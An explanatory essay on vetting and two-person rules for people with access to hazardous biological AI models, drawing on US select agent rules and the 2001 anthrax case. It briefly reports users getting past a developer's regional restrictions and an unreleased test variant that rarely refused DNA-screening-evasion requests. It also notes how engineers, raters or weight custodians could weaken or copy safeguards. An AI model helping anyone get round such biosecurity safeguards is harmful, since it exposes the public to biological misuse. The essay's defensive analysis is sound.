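# Personnel reliability and two-person rules for high-containment biological AI work

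## Hazardous biological models and the people who can misuse them

Personnel reliability is the practice of judging whether a person is fit to have access to something dangerous, both before the access begins and for as long as it lasts. A two-person rule requires that no one be alone with a dangerous item or perform a dangerous act alone. Nuclear weapons programs have relied on both for decades, and US laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens have adapted them. Both are now relevant to AI developers, because some models could help a trained person make a dangerous biological agent, and the people allowed to use or maintain such a model could misuse it.

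Locks, passwords and content filters separate permitted people from everyone else, but they do little to protect against a permitted person who turns out to be dangerous.

### Biological models

A biological model is an AI model, specialised or general, that can usefully design or reason about biological sequences, organisms or experiments. Evo 2 is a specialised model trained on genomes. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says Evo 2 can predict the effects of genetic variation and support design at the scale of a whole genome. Claude Mythos 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, is a general model that also writes software and reasons about physics. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes it as the company's most capable model for life sciences research.

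Biosecurity researchers at first expected general models to put existing knowledge within reach of novices, and specialised models to help experts design something worse than they could have managed alone. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, argue that this division is breaking down because general models can now operate the specialised ones. General models have also begun to do the design work themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) described general-purpose models designing proteins by reasoning and writing code. *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技, reported that 35 of 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs (10.9%) bound to their targets in the first laboratory round. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised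 design tool, had reported 19%. GPT-6.2 also still relied on specialised models to supply the amino-acid sequences and pick the candidates. The general model is behind, but close enough that a rule written only for specialised tools would miss part of the hazard.

Most biological software is not hazardous in this sense, so vetting everyone who uses a protein database would be unreasonable. The Frontier Model Forum excludes many tools for classification, interpretation and quality control, and focuses on those that materially help with design, engineering or experimental planning.

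A trained model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the owner's safeguards. Evo 2's developers published its weights. As a precaution, they had excluded genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, from the training data. Righetti and colleagues found that someone with no background in biology, helped by a coding agent, could partly undo that precaution in a weekend, though they judged the risk of misuse low because better public models already exist. Personnel measures such as vetting and two-person rules work only while an owner controls the weights, so they cannot help with a model like Evo 2. Some capable models also come from teams too small to have a security department. For example, three graduate students built Boltz-1, which matches the accuracy of the well-known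 protein model AlphaFold 3, in four months.

### The pathogen laboratory as a pattern

High-containment laboratories are the obvious precedent for models that their owners still control. In both cases, a small number of skilled people need regular access to something that could do great harm if it got out, and the work is valuable enough that banning it would be a significant loss.

In the United States, a select agent is a pathogen or toxin on a federal list, and anyone who possesses one must register. The most dangerous select agents, including the Ebola viruses, smallpox and the anthrax bacterium, are in Tier 1. The rules are in *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) in the eCFR, the online federal code, current to August 2026. A Tier 1 laboratory must have at least three security barriers, one of them monitored to detect attempts to get around it. It must also have an intrusion alarm wherever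 nobody is present, and either a response force that can arrive within 15 minutes or barriers that can delay an intruder until help arrives. Cleaners and repair workers without federal approval must be escorted continuously if they could gain access to the agents.

The definition of "access" in those rules applies especially well to computing. A person has access to an agent if they possess it or are able to gain possession of it. By that definition, a systems administrator who could open the file of model weights has access to the model, even if they have never opened the file.

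Laboratory containment combines biosafety, which guards against accidents, with biosecurity, which guards against theft and deliberate misuse. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that the debate about AI has concentrated on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents, which are frequent but usually less serious. That may be right for laboratories that adopt AI. For the AI model itself, biosecurity is the relevant precedent, because handling a file of weights cannot infect anyone.

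### Insiders, and three questions about a person

An insider is someone who misuses access they received legitimately. Insiders can be staff scientists, contractors or approved customers. The term excludes burglars and hackers with stolen passwords, though either may recruit or threaten an insider. It also excludes honest employees who make mistakes.

Checks on people tend to run together three questions that need different evidence:

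- Identity: is this really the person, and the institution, named on the application?
- Purpose: does the work they describe exist, and does it need this material or this capability?
- Reliability: can the institution trust them with it, now and in two years' time?

A passport shows who an applicant is, and a research plan helps show what they intend to do. Nothing they submit on the first day can settle how they will behave later.

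The eCFR rules treat identity, legitimate need and character as separate questions. Amounts of certain toxins below a set limit are exempt from registration, but a supplier who passes them on must still document who the recipient is and what legitimate need the recipient claims. No one has to assess the recipient's character. The rules require that assessment, the most demanding of the three, only for people with access to Tier 1 agents, the most dangerous group. The laboratory must assess them before granting access and for as long as they have it, and colleagues must report incidents or conditions that bear on a person's fitness. The Biosecurity Data Levels that Righetti and colleagues describe, a newer proposal for pathogen data, would require accredited identity and an approved use for especially worrying new datasets, but not an assessment of character.

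A person's eligibility for access and their intent need separate checks, because someone can pass one and fail the other. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a report from Anthropic that users had bypassed its safeguards, including regional restrictions. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that they intended harm, so their purpose may well have been legitimate even though they were ineligible. The reverse case is the scientist whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, who had a verified identity and a genuine research post.

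### Five roles around a model

What an insider could do depends on their role in relation to the model. Five roles matter, and one person in a small organisation may hold several.

Outside users have ordinary accounts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, and that Fable's strong biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to all users. Outside users can only submit queries, which are subject to those safeguards. Their particular advantage is that no one has assessed them. They are also numerous and can try again under another name.

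A user with biological safeguards switched off works for an organisation that the developer has approved. Mythos 5.2 does not have Fable's biology safeguards, and biomedical research organisations must apply to use it, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI's trusted access program for GPT-Rosalind similarly gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Such a user can ask a dangerous question directly and receive a full answer, and the request may look exactly like legitimate work. They cannot change what anyone else receives or take a copy of the model.

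A contractor who tests or rates outputs may see more than any customer. The biosecurity group SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for three weeks before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers had one variant without the system-level filters for biology and another, never released, without any biological safeguards. They found that an early variant with the filters off rarely refused requests on a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every one. The episode speaks well of outside testing, but it also shows that testers can know of a weakness before the developer has fixed it, which sets their role apart. A dishonest tester could leave such a finding out of the report, and a dishonest rater, whose scores feed into training, could mark harmful answers as acceptable.

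The engineer who can change safeguards has the widest reach, because none of the three roles above can change the safeguards that apply to other people. That repair to GPT-6.2 Astra altered the behaviour of a model that went on public release days later, and an engineer with the same permissions could weaken the safeguards instead. One edit could open a capability to outside users who never passed any check. A subtler edit could exempt a single account or stop the system recording what that account does.

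The last group is the custodians of the weights, who administer the machines that store or run the model. Custodians may know no biology and may never query the model, but they can copy it, and the owner's filters, logs and account suspensions do not work on a copy in other hands. The owner can at least partly reverse the other four kinds of misuse by closing an account or restoring a setting, but it cannot take back a copied file.

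### A stolen vial and a stolen file

The comparison with a laboratory starts to strain once something has gone missing, because with a file nothing does.

| | Vial of a pathogen | Model weights | Output of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner finds missing | A container, if someone counts | Nothing | Nothing |
| Where the thief has to be | In the building | Anywhere with a working login | Anywhere with a working login |
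| Further copies | Need a laboratory | Exact and nearly free | Exact and nearly free |
| What the thief then holds | The agent itself | A tool that needs computers and a capable user | A design or advice that may be wrong |

Laboratories rely on counts to keep track of their stock. Under the eCFR rules, a registered laboratory must audit the affected stock in long-term storage when a collection moves, when a principal investigator arrives or leaves, and after any theft or loss. Counting tubes is an imperfect check because living agents multiply. It cannot detect the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. The owner has to monitor records of who read the file and how much data left the network instead.

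Physical distance matters as much as copying because reliability programs depend on colleagues noticing when somebody has changed. The select agent rules even require the laboratory's responsible official to be there in person, "not merely" by telephone or video. Colleagues are much less likely to notice changes in an engineer who works from home in another time zone.

Stealing the file is less dangerous in one respect, because a design still has to be turned into a physical thing. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI-generated designs need synthesis and testing before anyone knows whether they work. In the GPT-6 results, roughly nine in ten designs failed to bind in the first round. The models did better in a second round, where they reworked parts of existing antibodies and similar molecules. 凤凰网科技 reports that 128 of 182 redesigned sequences bound in one test and 179 of 272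 in another. These were benign proteins in professional hands, so the rates aren't direct evidence about pathogens. They do suggest that the protection provided by failed designs varies a good deal with the task and can't be relied on to stay the same. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes laboratories, trained staff, equipment and experimental validation as barriers that still limit misuse but are weakening, and it lists insiders among the reasons. The most worrying person is probably someone who has both laboratory access and an unrestricted account.

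### What US law covers in late 2026

Select agent law governs materials. The purpose clause of the eCFR rules refers to the "possession, use, and transfer of select agents and toxins", and a certificate of registration is valid for one physical location. The list includes genetic material, such as nucleic acids that can produce infectious forms of the listed viruses, but the rules define synthetic nucleic acids as molecules, so they don't cover a sequence stored on a disk. Under the information security rules, a registered laboratory must restrict files related to its agents to people whose jobs require them, and must protect the computers that control its doors and records. These duties also depend on holding agents, so they don't apply to a company that holds a biological model but no agents.

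Criminal law has the same focus. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a person who transfers a select agent to someone they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is unregistered faces up to five years in prison. A broader offence in the Code covers anyone who knowingly develops, produces or acquires a biological weapon, and would presumably apply to a person who used a model to do so. Neither provision specifies whom a developer may trust with the model beforehand.

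In July 2026, the White House replaced the earlier federal policies on risky biological research with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways and could have serious consequences for society. An independent panel must first review any project that might meet that definition. The policy applies to proposals that include plans to create or modify such an agent based on computer work. However, purely computational research, including building models and using them to design novel agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern".

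That exception depends on who the researchers are and where they work. The term "entity of concern" covers research in a listed country, or work outside the United States by a listed institution or individual. In terms of the three questions, it tests identity and affiliation, so an American employee of an American company passes whatever their state of mind. The policy also binds only those who seek or receive federal life sciences funding. It strongly encourages other institutions doing comparable research to adopt equivalent oversight, and it leaves the select agent rules unchanged. It also promises an interagency group to monitor developments in AI.

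On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers that check both customers and sequences. The Congressional Research Service notes that these duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of biological models. It also finds no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond the select agent program, and no federal statute that grants broad authority to regulate AI in biology. The Belfer Center says that no comprehensive federal regime requires security standards for model weights.

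The US government can also use export controls. Anthropic lists an announcement that export controls on an earlier model, Mythos 5, had been lifted and access restored for a set of US organisations, so the government has restricted a model of this class at least once. Export controls limit who may receive a model, but they do not require its owner to assess the engineers and custodians who already have it. Federal biosecurity law leaves that decision to the company.

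## The 2001 anthrax letters as an insider case

The 2001 anthrax letters are a famous precedent for companies deciding whom to trust with a biological AI model. That autumn, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and the FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory. The Army had hired him in 1980, given him a security clearance and made him custodian of the spores. No court ever tested the FBI's conclusion, but much of the vetting that US laboratories now do is a response to it.

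### The letters and the investigation

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes two mailings. Letters to the NBC newsreader Tom Brokaw and the New York Post were postmarked 18 September 2001, and letters to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy were postmarked 9 October. At least one more letter probably went to a publisher in Boca Raton, Florida, though investigators never found the envelope. The notes inside were written to look like the work of Islamist terrorists. At least 22 people developed anthrax, half from inhaling spores and half through the skin. Five died: a photo editor, two postal workers, a hospital employee and a 94-year-old woman. Another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and one postal centre in Washington stayed shut for more than two years.

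In the early years the FBI did not know whether a state, a terrorist group or a lone individual was responsible. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which the U.S. Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had kept since the 1980s. In August 2002 the public learned that Steven Hatfill, who had worked there from 1997 to 1999, was a "person of interest". His job had given him access to the strain. He also seemed to know how an attack by post would work, but biodefence researchers often devised such scenarios for training. In 2001 he had filled several prescriptions for the antibiotic used against inhaled anthrax, but these were for a persistent infection. Investigators conclusively excluded him only when genetic analysis traced the spores to a single flask, RMR-1029, kept in rooms he had never been able to enter.

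The flask belonged to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines. The Department of Justice said that he was alone at night in the laboratory that held the flask in the days before each mailing, that this was unusual for him, and that he could not give investigators a legitimate reason for it. The samples he gave the FBI in 2002 were questionable. His vaccine program had been close to failure and recovered after the attacks. He also had a 40-year obsession with a sorority, Kappa Kappa Gamma, and the letters came from a postbox outside its Princeton office.

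Agents searched Bruce Ivins's home in November 2007. In July 2008 he spoke in group therapy of plans to kill co-workers and others who had wronged him. He killed himself later that month, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case and named him as the sole culprit.

### The behavioural panel

In July 2009 Royce Lamberth, chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, authorised a group of outside experts to study Ivins's mental health and draw lessons for preventing another attack, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* (2011). Gregory Saathoff, a psychiatrist at the University of Virginia, chaired this Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, which had nine members, all volunteers. The Washington Times (2011) listed their fields as behavioural science, toxicology, medicine, terrorism and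 organisational systems. The panel worked from the FBI's case files and from psychiatric records that the court had unsealed for it, and published a redacted version of its 285-page report in March 2011.

The panel concluded that Ivins should never have had a clearance or worked with dangerous pathogens. Ryan (2011), in *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable*, quotes Saathoff as saying that Ivins already had a long history of "diagnosable mental illness" in 1980, which would have disqualified him "had this been known". The panel added that the information was in his medical record and that personnel staff could have obtained it if they had pursued it. KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011), citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the panel also said the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented".

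That depends on which warning signs anyone could have seen. Some of the strangest were well hidden. Ivins would drive three hours or more to a sorority house, look at it for about ten minutes and drive home. He also twice broke in and stole ritual materials, and he used more than a dozen false names over the years. In The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*, Saathoff said the panel was struck by his "ability to lead a parallel life". An ordinary supervisor would probably not have discovered any of this.

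Ivins described his mental state to a friend and a co-worker. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* (2008) quotes an April 2000 email in which he told the friend that he sometimes felt he was "a few feet away watching me do it" as he worked. According to an affidavit reported by The Washington Times (2008), he told the co-worker that he had "incredible paranoid delusional thoughts at times" and feared losing control of his behaviour. But he said these things in confidence, and he was a popular man who wrote comic verse for colleagues' retirements.

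Ivins's clinicians knew the most about him. Ronald Schouten, a psychiatrist on the panel, later said in a talk summarised by Gustavson in *NTI Seminar* that therapists had described Ivins as one of the "creepiest" patients they had seen and believed him capable of the attacks. Ivins had kept a list of people he wanted to harm.

### How the checks passed him

Ivins received his clearance in 1980 because nobody had assembled his history. emptywheel's *New Standard for Justice* (2011), a blog post hostile to the panel, quotes the panel's complaint that the laboratory hired him "despite criminal behavior and sabotage of his colleague's research". It is less clear that anyone in the Army knew about the criminal behavior or the sabotage at the time.

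Later paperwork gave the Army better chances to spot a problem. Ivins wrote question marks on forms that asked about depression and multiple personality disorder. Nobody followed up, though a reviewer didn't need any psychiatric skill to see that he hadn't answered. emptywheel dates one of these forms to 1987. According to Schouten, therapists also sent in letters that should have raised concern, but nobody read them because of their "length and illegibility".

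After hiring Ivins, the Army relied on the people around him to monitor him. An Army fact sheet that The Christian Science Monitor obtained in 2008 described continuous evaluation by supervisors and fellow workers. Workers could lose access to pathogens because of outside medical treatment or prescription drugs, and a supervisor who saw signs of strain could temporarily suspend a worker's entry. These safeguards depended on someone noticing a problem or the worker disclosing it. Ivins's superiors may not have known that he sought psychiatric help in 2000. They had at least one natural occasion to ask. The laboratory took him off its Special Immunization Program in spring 2001 and reinstated him on 7 September, 11 days before the first postmark, according to emptywheel's *Anthrax Investigation Timeline*.

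The laboratory's wider security was also poor. *Secret Reports* (Gordon and Engelberg, 2011) describes two confidential reviews from 2002, one by Sandia National Laboratories and one by Army auditors. New staff had started work with dangerous pathogens before their background checks were finished. The personnel database omitted 213 employees and still listed 80 who had left. An Army regulation on hazardous biological materials had been in force for 22 years, but it was unknown at two of the three laboratories at Fort Detrick and ignored as outdated at the third.

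A formal personnel reliability program came too late to affect the letters. *The Army Biological Personnel Reliability Program* (U.S. Army, 2009) traces the program to an inspector general's review in 2001, and USAMRIID adopted the wider biological security program in 2003. Whatever his formal status under it, Ivins kept his access for about four more years, during which the FBI became suspicious of him. In April 2004, an agent went into the containment suite with him to seize the flask, and he continued working there.

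A lawyer interviewed by The Christian Science Monitor suggested that the FBI may not have wanted to alert him. The Army says it withdrew his access on 1 November 2007, the day of the search. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Army Issues New Regulations on “Biological Surety”* (2008) cites a Washington Post report that he kept his clearance and laboratory access until 10 July 2008. The two dates may refer to different permissions. On either date, the criminal inquiry and the personnel check had conflicting aims, since investigators may want a suspect to stay in place and a reliability program ought to remove him.

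### Doubts about the FBI's conclusion

The most careful outside criticism concerns the science and comes from the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI had requested. A committee of 16 scientists spent 18 months on it. Its chair, Alice Gast, told the Associated Press (2011) that the evidence was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated". The committee considered the link between the letters and flask RMR-1029 weaker than the Department of Justice had claimed. It also rejected the claim that the sender must have had significant technical skill, since experts had told it that preparing the spores could have taken between two days and several months.

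The point about skill matters because the Department had ruled out other people partly for lack of skill. Gordon and Engelberg report that the FBI eliminated as many as 419 people who could have had access to the flask or to spores Ivins had shared. Sandia's reviewers found that a tube of his spores had sat for weeks in a refrigerator in another building. The Department replied that it had investigated everyone with even theoretical access. Still, bad records make such eliminations harder to trust.

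The National Research Council did not review the behavioural evidence or the traditional detective work, so its doubts do not apply to the night hours or the emails. The FBI answered that it had always relied on the whole investigation. The case was still circumstantial. The envelopes carried no fingerprints, no fibre on them matched anything from the searches, and none of 1,014 sets of photocopier samples matched the letters. The US attorney said in 2008 that he could prove Ivins's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Ivins's lawyer, Paul Kemp, complained to The Washington Times (2008) of "heaps of innuendo" and a lack of real evidence.

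The behavioural panel can't settle whether Ivins was guilty. Its members never examined him, because he died before the panel was formed, and they read his records knowing what the FBI had accused him of. In The Hospitalist's *Use of Psychological Profile to Infer Ivins's Guilt Is Problematic*, the forensic psychiatrist Annette Hanson objected that the panel claimed not to focus on guilt and then pronounced him guilty. She also pointed to its ties with law enforcement. Saathoff, a longtime FBI consultant, had reviewed the psychiatric records after Ivins's death and then proposed the panel, and the FBI paid its $38,000 in expenses. Saathoff said that no government agency had reviewed or altered the report before the panel finished it. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) adds that the panel did not try to apply a bioterrorist profile and that no member believes one exists.

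Hindsight is probably a bigger problem than bias. The sorority postbox looks damning to a reader who already suspects Ivins. But emptywheel points out that it was almost three and a half hours from his home and that there were chapters much closer. The obsession alone does not explain why he would have chosen the distant one. The FBI's account is still more likely than any rival explanation, but it is less certain than it would be if he had been convicted at trial.

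### Testing the usual controls

Some doubt remains about whether Ivins sent the letters, so it is worth considering how each of the usual controls would have worked if he did and if he did not.

If Ivins sent the letters, an entry check in 1980 could have stopped him, but only if it was thorough. A check of criminal records might well have found nothing. *The Bruce Ivins I Knew* (Moughty, 2011) reports that a colleague from graduate school had seen his "dark side", so an investigator who tracked down people from his past might have learned enough to exclude him. The Army would then have lost more than two decades of vaccine research by a man who won a top Defense Department award in 2003. If he was innocent, the same check would have excluded a troubled scientist without stopping the real sender. The Army would still have been wrong to clear him under its own standard, as the panel reads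 it, but that mistake would have had nothing to do with the letters.

Of the checks on the person, a review of medical records had the best chance of working. Ivins's clinicians had the relevant information, and on the panel's account a reviewer who read it would have withdrawn his access. One of the panel's 14 recommendations was to make consent to the release of medical records a condition of a clearance. But Hanson mentions that Ivins had signed several releases during his career, and the Army did not use the records it could get, so consent was not the main obstacle in his case.

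Employer access to therapists' notes may also keep some people out of therapy, and then nobody would hear a threat they might have voiced there. Reynolds (2011), in *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*, quotes the panel's finding that only Ivins's involuntary commitment in 2008 prevented a mass shooting. The warning that led to his commitment came from a therapy session.

Even if Ivins did not send the letters, his records would still have justified taking him off dangerous work, at least for a time. But the threats he made in July 2008 are a poor guide to what a reviewer would have found in 2001, because they came after months of searches and interviews.

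Peer reporting would probably have failed. At least two people had heard Ivins describe alarming symptoms before or around the time of the attacks, but he had confided in them as friends. One Defense Department co-worker later told an investigator that "there's no way Bruce Ivins did it". Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, call this the halo effect, in which people assume that a colleague they like is also trustworthy. A report might have led to a temporary suspension under the Army's rules, a tolerable mistake if he was harmless. Colleagues are more likely to speak up when the result is a few weeks away from the laboratory rather than the end of a career.

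A second person in the laboratory would have made the crime, as the FBI describes it, much harder, because the Department of Justice's account relies on Bruce Ivins spending long hours alone with the flask and the equipment. This safeguard would not have required colleagues to diagnose him or report a friend. Door records were a weak substitute for a second person. According to emptywheel's timeline, he worked late for two and a quarter hours on each of three consecutive days before the first mailing, and an alarm sensitive enough to catch that would go off constantly in a busy laboratory.

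However, Sandia's team found that a worker could conceal the removal of a small amount of a pathogen and that a companion might not notice. The National Research Council's committee and the FBI agreed that spores from the flask would have needed at least one more stage of growth to produce the material in the letters. If no second person was present during that growth, a two-person rule would have achieved little. If Ivins was innocent, this is also the rule's main weakness. It would have restrained any other insider at Fort Detrick, whatever their history, but it could not have stopped someone who used a sample elsewhere.

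Inventory checks would almost certainly not have caught the culprit, whoever was guilty. Ivins was the flask's custodian, and a PBS Frontline collection of case documents includes the 1997 receipt record with his name on it. He could also have grown more spores to replace any he took. The laboratory had trouble with its counts for years. The Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research* describes a halt to work in early 2009 over how the laboratory counted its stock. Staff had been checking that everything in the database was on the shelf, but the Army wanted them to check that everything on the shelf was in the database. Only the Army's method would find an unrecorded vial, and neither would find an unrecorded vial that had left the building. Records of who had received the spores did later help investigators narrow the list of suspects.

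Ivins had both custody of the anthrax and the expertise to use it. An AI company can often give custody of model weights to people without expertise in biology, but a custodian could still pass a copy to a biologist.

### How far one case can go

If the FBI is right, this one case shows that a respected scientist with a clearance can use his own laboratory's material to kill people, and no employer can treat a clearance as proof of good character. Even if Ivins was innocent, the Ames strain almost certainly came from a laboratory. Sandia's reviewers cited a 2001 study that found 11 cases in which terrorists or other non-state groups obtained biological agents from legitimate collections. Those cases don't establish that an insider helped, but they make it hard to assume that a laboratory's agents will stay inside it.

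The case cannot show how often insiders attack or how well any check would identify them. The panel studied one man because of what the FBI said he had done. To learn whether his symptoms predict violence, researchers would need to know how many other scientists had similar symptoms and harmed nobody. Investigators also had facts about Hatfill that looked suggestive, and he was the wrong man. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) warned of the "formidable challenges" of screening individuals two years before the panel reported.

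Expert panels had decided that microbiologists doing unclassified research did not need intrusive monitoring. In *Lessons not learned*, Culp argues from the anthrax letters that these microbiologists should accept the same scrutiny as scientists who work with nuclear weapons. The argument is fair as a call for consistency, since a pathogen can also kill large numbers of people. But although a looser approach did not catch Ivins, the letters don't show that the nuclear approach would have.

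The panel's claim that the attacks could have been "anticipated" is therefore too strong. The Army could reasonably have decided that Ivins was unfit to work with anthrax without anyone foreseeing that he would mail it to a senator. A reliability program only has to judge whether people are fit for the work, and it should expect to find many people unfit who would never have hurt anyone.

The case best supports the rule that someone should be responsible for reading what a check collects and following up on incomplete answers. The Army had the question marks and the therapists' letters but did not act on them, which was a failure whether or not Ivins sent the anthrax.

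## Background checks and suitability assessments in the Select Agent Program

In the United States, a scientist who wants to work with anthrax or another Tier 1 agent must pass two checks. For the security risk assessment, the FBI searches government records for anything that legally bars the person. For the suitability assessment, which is required only for Tier 1 work, the laboratory makes its own continuing judgement of the person's character.

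Congress ordered the FBI's records check soon after the 2001 anthrax letters. The suitability assessment followed a decade later, after the FBI had blamed the letters on Bruce Ivins, who had kept his access to select agents for years while the records check was in place.

### The FBI's records check

The government regulated the movement of pathogens before it regulated the people who held them. *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues) traces the rules to Larry Wayne Harris, a member of the Aryan Nations who illegally obtained plague bacteria from an American culture collection. Congress responded with a 1996 law, and the first regulations under it dealt mainly with transfers between laboratories. After the 2001 attacks, the USA PATRIOT Act barred a class of "restricted persons" from possessing select agents. The Public Health Security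 and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 then required people and laboratories to register and created the FBI's background check.

The FBI was slow to process security risk assessments at first. In November 2003 it had 3,855 applications waiting, 628 of them for more than 45 days, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). By June 2004 the FBI had cut the number waiting to 401.

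The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's inspection service, APHIS, run the program jointly. CDC explains that everyone who will have access to an agent must apply for approval, even if the institution only stores agents in a freezer. The responsible official, who answers to the government for the institution's compliance, and any owner or director who manages its work with agents must also apply. The job categories on the application form include janitors and IT staff. Repair workers without approval need an escort, though extra locks can be used instead.

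People cannot apply on their own initiative; the responsible official must first enter their name in the program's online system and give them an identification number. The applicant then completes a form and sends it, with fingerprints, directly to the FBI. Walker and Cassidy (2024), two of the FBI's bioterrorism risk analysts, say the FBI searches criminal, immigration, national security and other databases. An older filing, the National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition*, lists some of these databases, including the FBI's fingerprint and crime databases, military records of dishonourable discharges, and a registry of people in the country unlawfully. The FBI reports its findings, and CDC or APHIS grants or refuses access.

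The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* lists the grounds that make someone a restricted person. They cover anyone who:

- is under indictment for, or has a conviction for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- is a fugitive from justice
- unlawfully uses a controlled substance
- is in the United States unlawfully
- has a past commitment to a mental institution, or a legal finding that they are, in the statute's words, a "mental defective"
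- is a national of a country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are a permanent US resident, or acts for such a country's government
- has a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- belongs to a terrorist organisation or acts for one.

Under the U.S. Code, the program may also refuse or limit access if a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects someone of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation, or of being a foreign power's agent.

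A database search detects some disqualifying factors much better than others. A serious conviction leaves a record, but drug use often doesn't, so the FBI will probably not find out about it unless the applicant has an arrest on file or admits to it.

Approval lasts for up to three years, compared with five before 2012. The National Research Council noted in 2009 that the FBI also monitors selected databases between renewals and receives an automatic notice in some cases, such as when police arrest and fingerprint an approved person. CDC says that an institution must report immediately when it terminates someone's access, but need not report a suspension. This is a weakness because someone suspended by one laboratory could keep working at another whose staff don't know about the suspension. It can affect only a few people, since 8,902 people held 9,225 approvals at the end of 2024, which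 means at most 323 had access at more than one institution.

In 2009 an applicant could appeal only to correct a factual error, and a bar was permanent however old the offence. The National Research Council recommended that appeals also consider how long ago the offence happened and any mitigating circumstances, as officials do for ordinary federal clearances. Applicants now have 180 days to appeal, but they must still state the factual basis, and neither CDC nor APHIS can waive a bar that Congress wrote into criminal law. An applicant can show that the FBI has confused them with someone else, but it won't help to argue that a conviction from 30 years ago no longer matters.

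Refusals are rare. In 2024, the year covered by its latest annual report, the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals, counting renewals and approvals at additional institutions, and barred 18 people, or about one refusal for every 234 approvals. The most common reason, in seven cases, was that the person was in the country unlawfully. The grounds for refusal are public, so many people who know they would fail presumably never apply, and employers may screen out others before they apply.

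### The 2009 argument over a national reliability program

The FBI's announcement about Ivins in August 2008 raised the question of whether a records check was enough. President George W. Bush set up a working group on laboratory security, and White House staff asked the National Research Council and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the government's expert board on the misuse of biology, for advice. One option was a national personnel reliability program like those for nuclear weapons, with uniform rules for certifying and monitoring everyone who handled select agents.

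In 2009, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised against creating a personnel reliability program for select agent work. It found too little evidence of a reduction in insider threat to justify the burden on laboratories, and it worried that intrusive rules would drive good scientists out of the field. It wanted institutions instead to hire more carefully and build a culture in which researchers feel responsible for one another's conduct.

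The National Research Council's committee reached a similar position. It recommended keeping the FBI's check, with the wider appeal, but doubted that tougher screening would help. The share of applicants who are real security risks is unknown and probably very small, so a test strict enough to catch them would also fail many harmless people. The committee said that none of the available tests was a "silver bullet". It endorsed an earlier panel's rejection of the polygraph, which would wrongly accuse too many loyal employees and still miss too many serious threats. It had too little information to conclude that drug testing would significantly reduce the risk. It also decided against adding credit history to the FBI's check, because there was no meaningful baseline for comparison, though it thought managers should take notice of sudden, unexplained wealth.

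The committee had more faith in the people who work alongside an insider every day. The FBI then repeated its check every five years, and a check that infrequent will miss most of what happens in someone's life in between. Research on insiders in other fields had found that spontaneous acts are rare, that warning signs often come first, and that people without training tend to miss those signs. The committee therefore wanted training, confidential ways to raise a concern, and help for staff who admit to a problem. This argument is reasonable, but it relies heavily on colleagues being willing to speak up, and the people Ivins confided in apparently were not.

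The committee also objected to the length of the select agent list, which had more than 80 entries, all under the same security rules. The National Research Council argued that this drew attention away from the few agents that posed the greatest danger. It recommended sorting the list by each agent's potential as a weapon and matching the rules to the risk. In one survey the committee cited, more than 90 per cent of lead scientists at federally funded biodefence centres said the government should regulate select agents, and a majority worried about whether they were complying with the rules.

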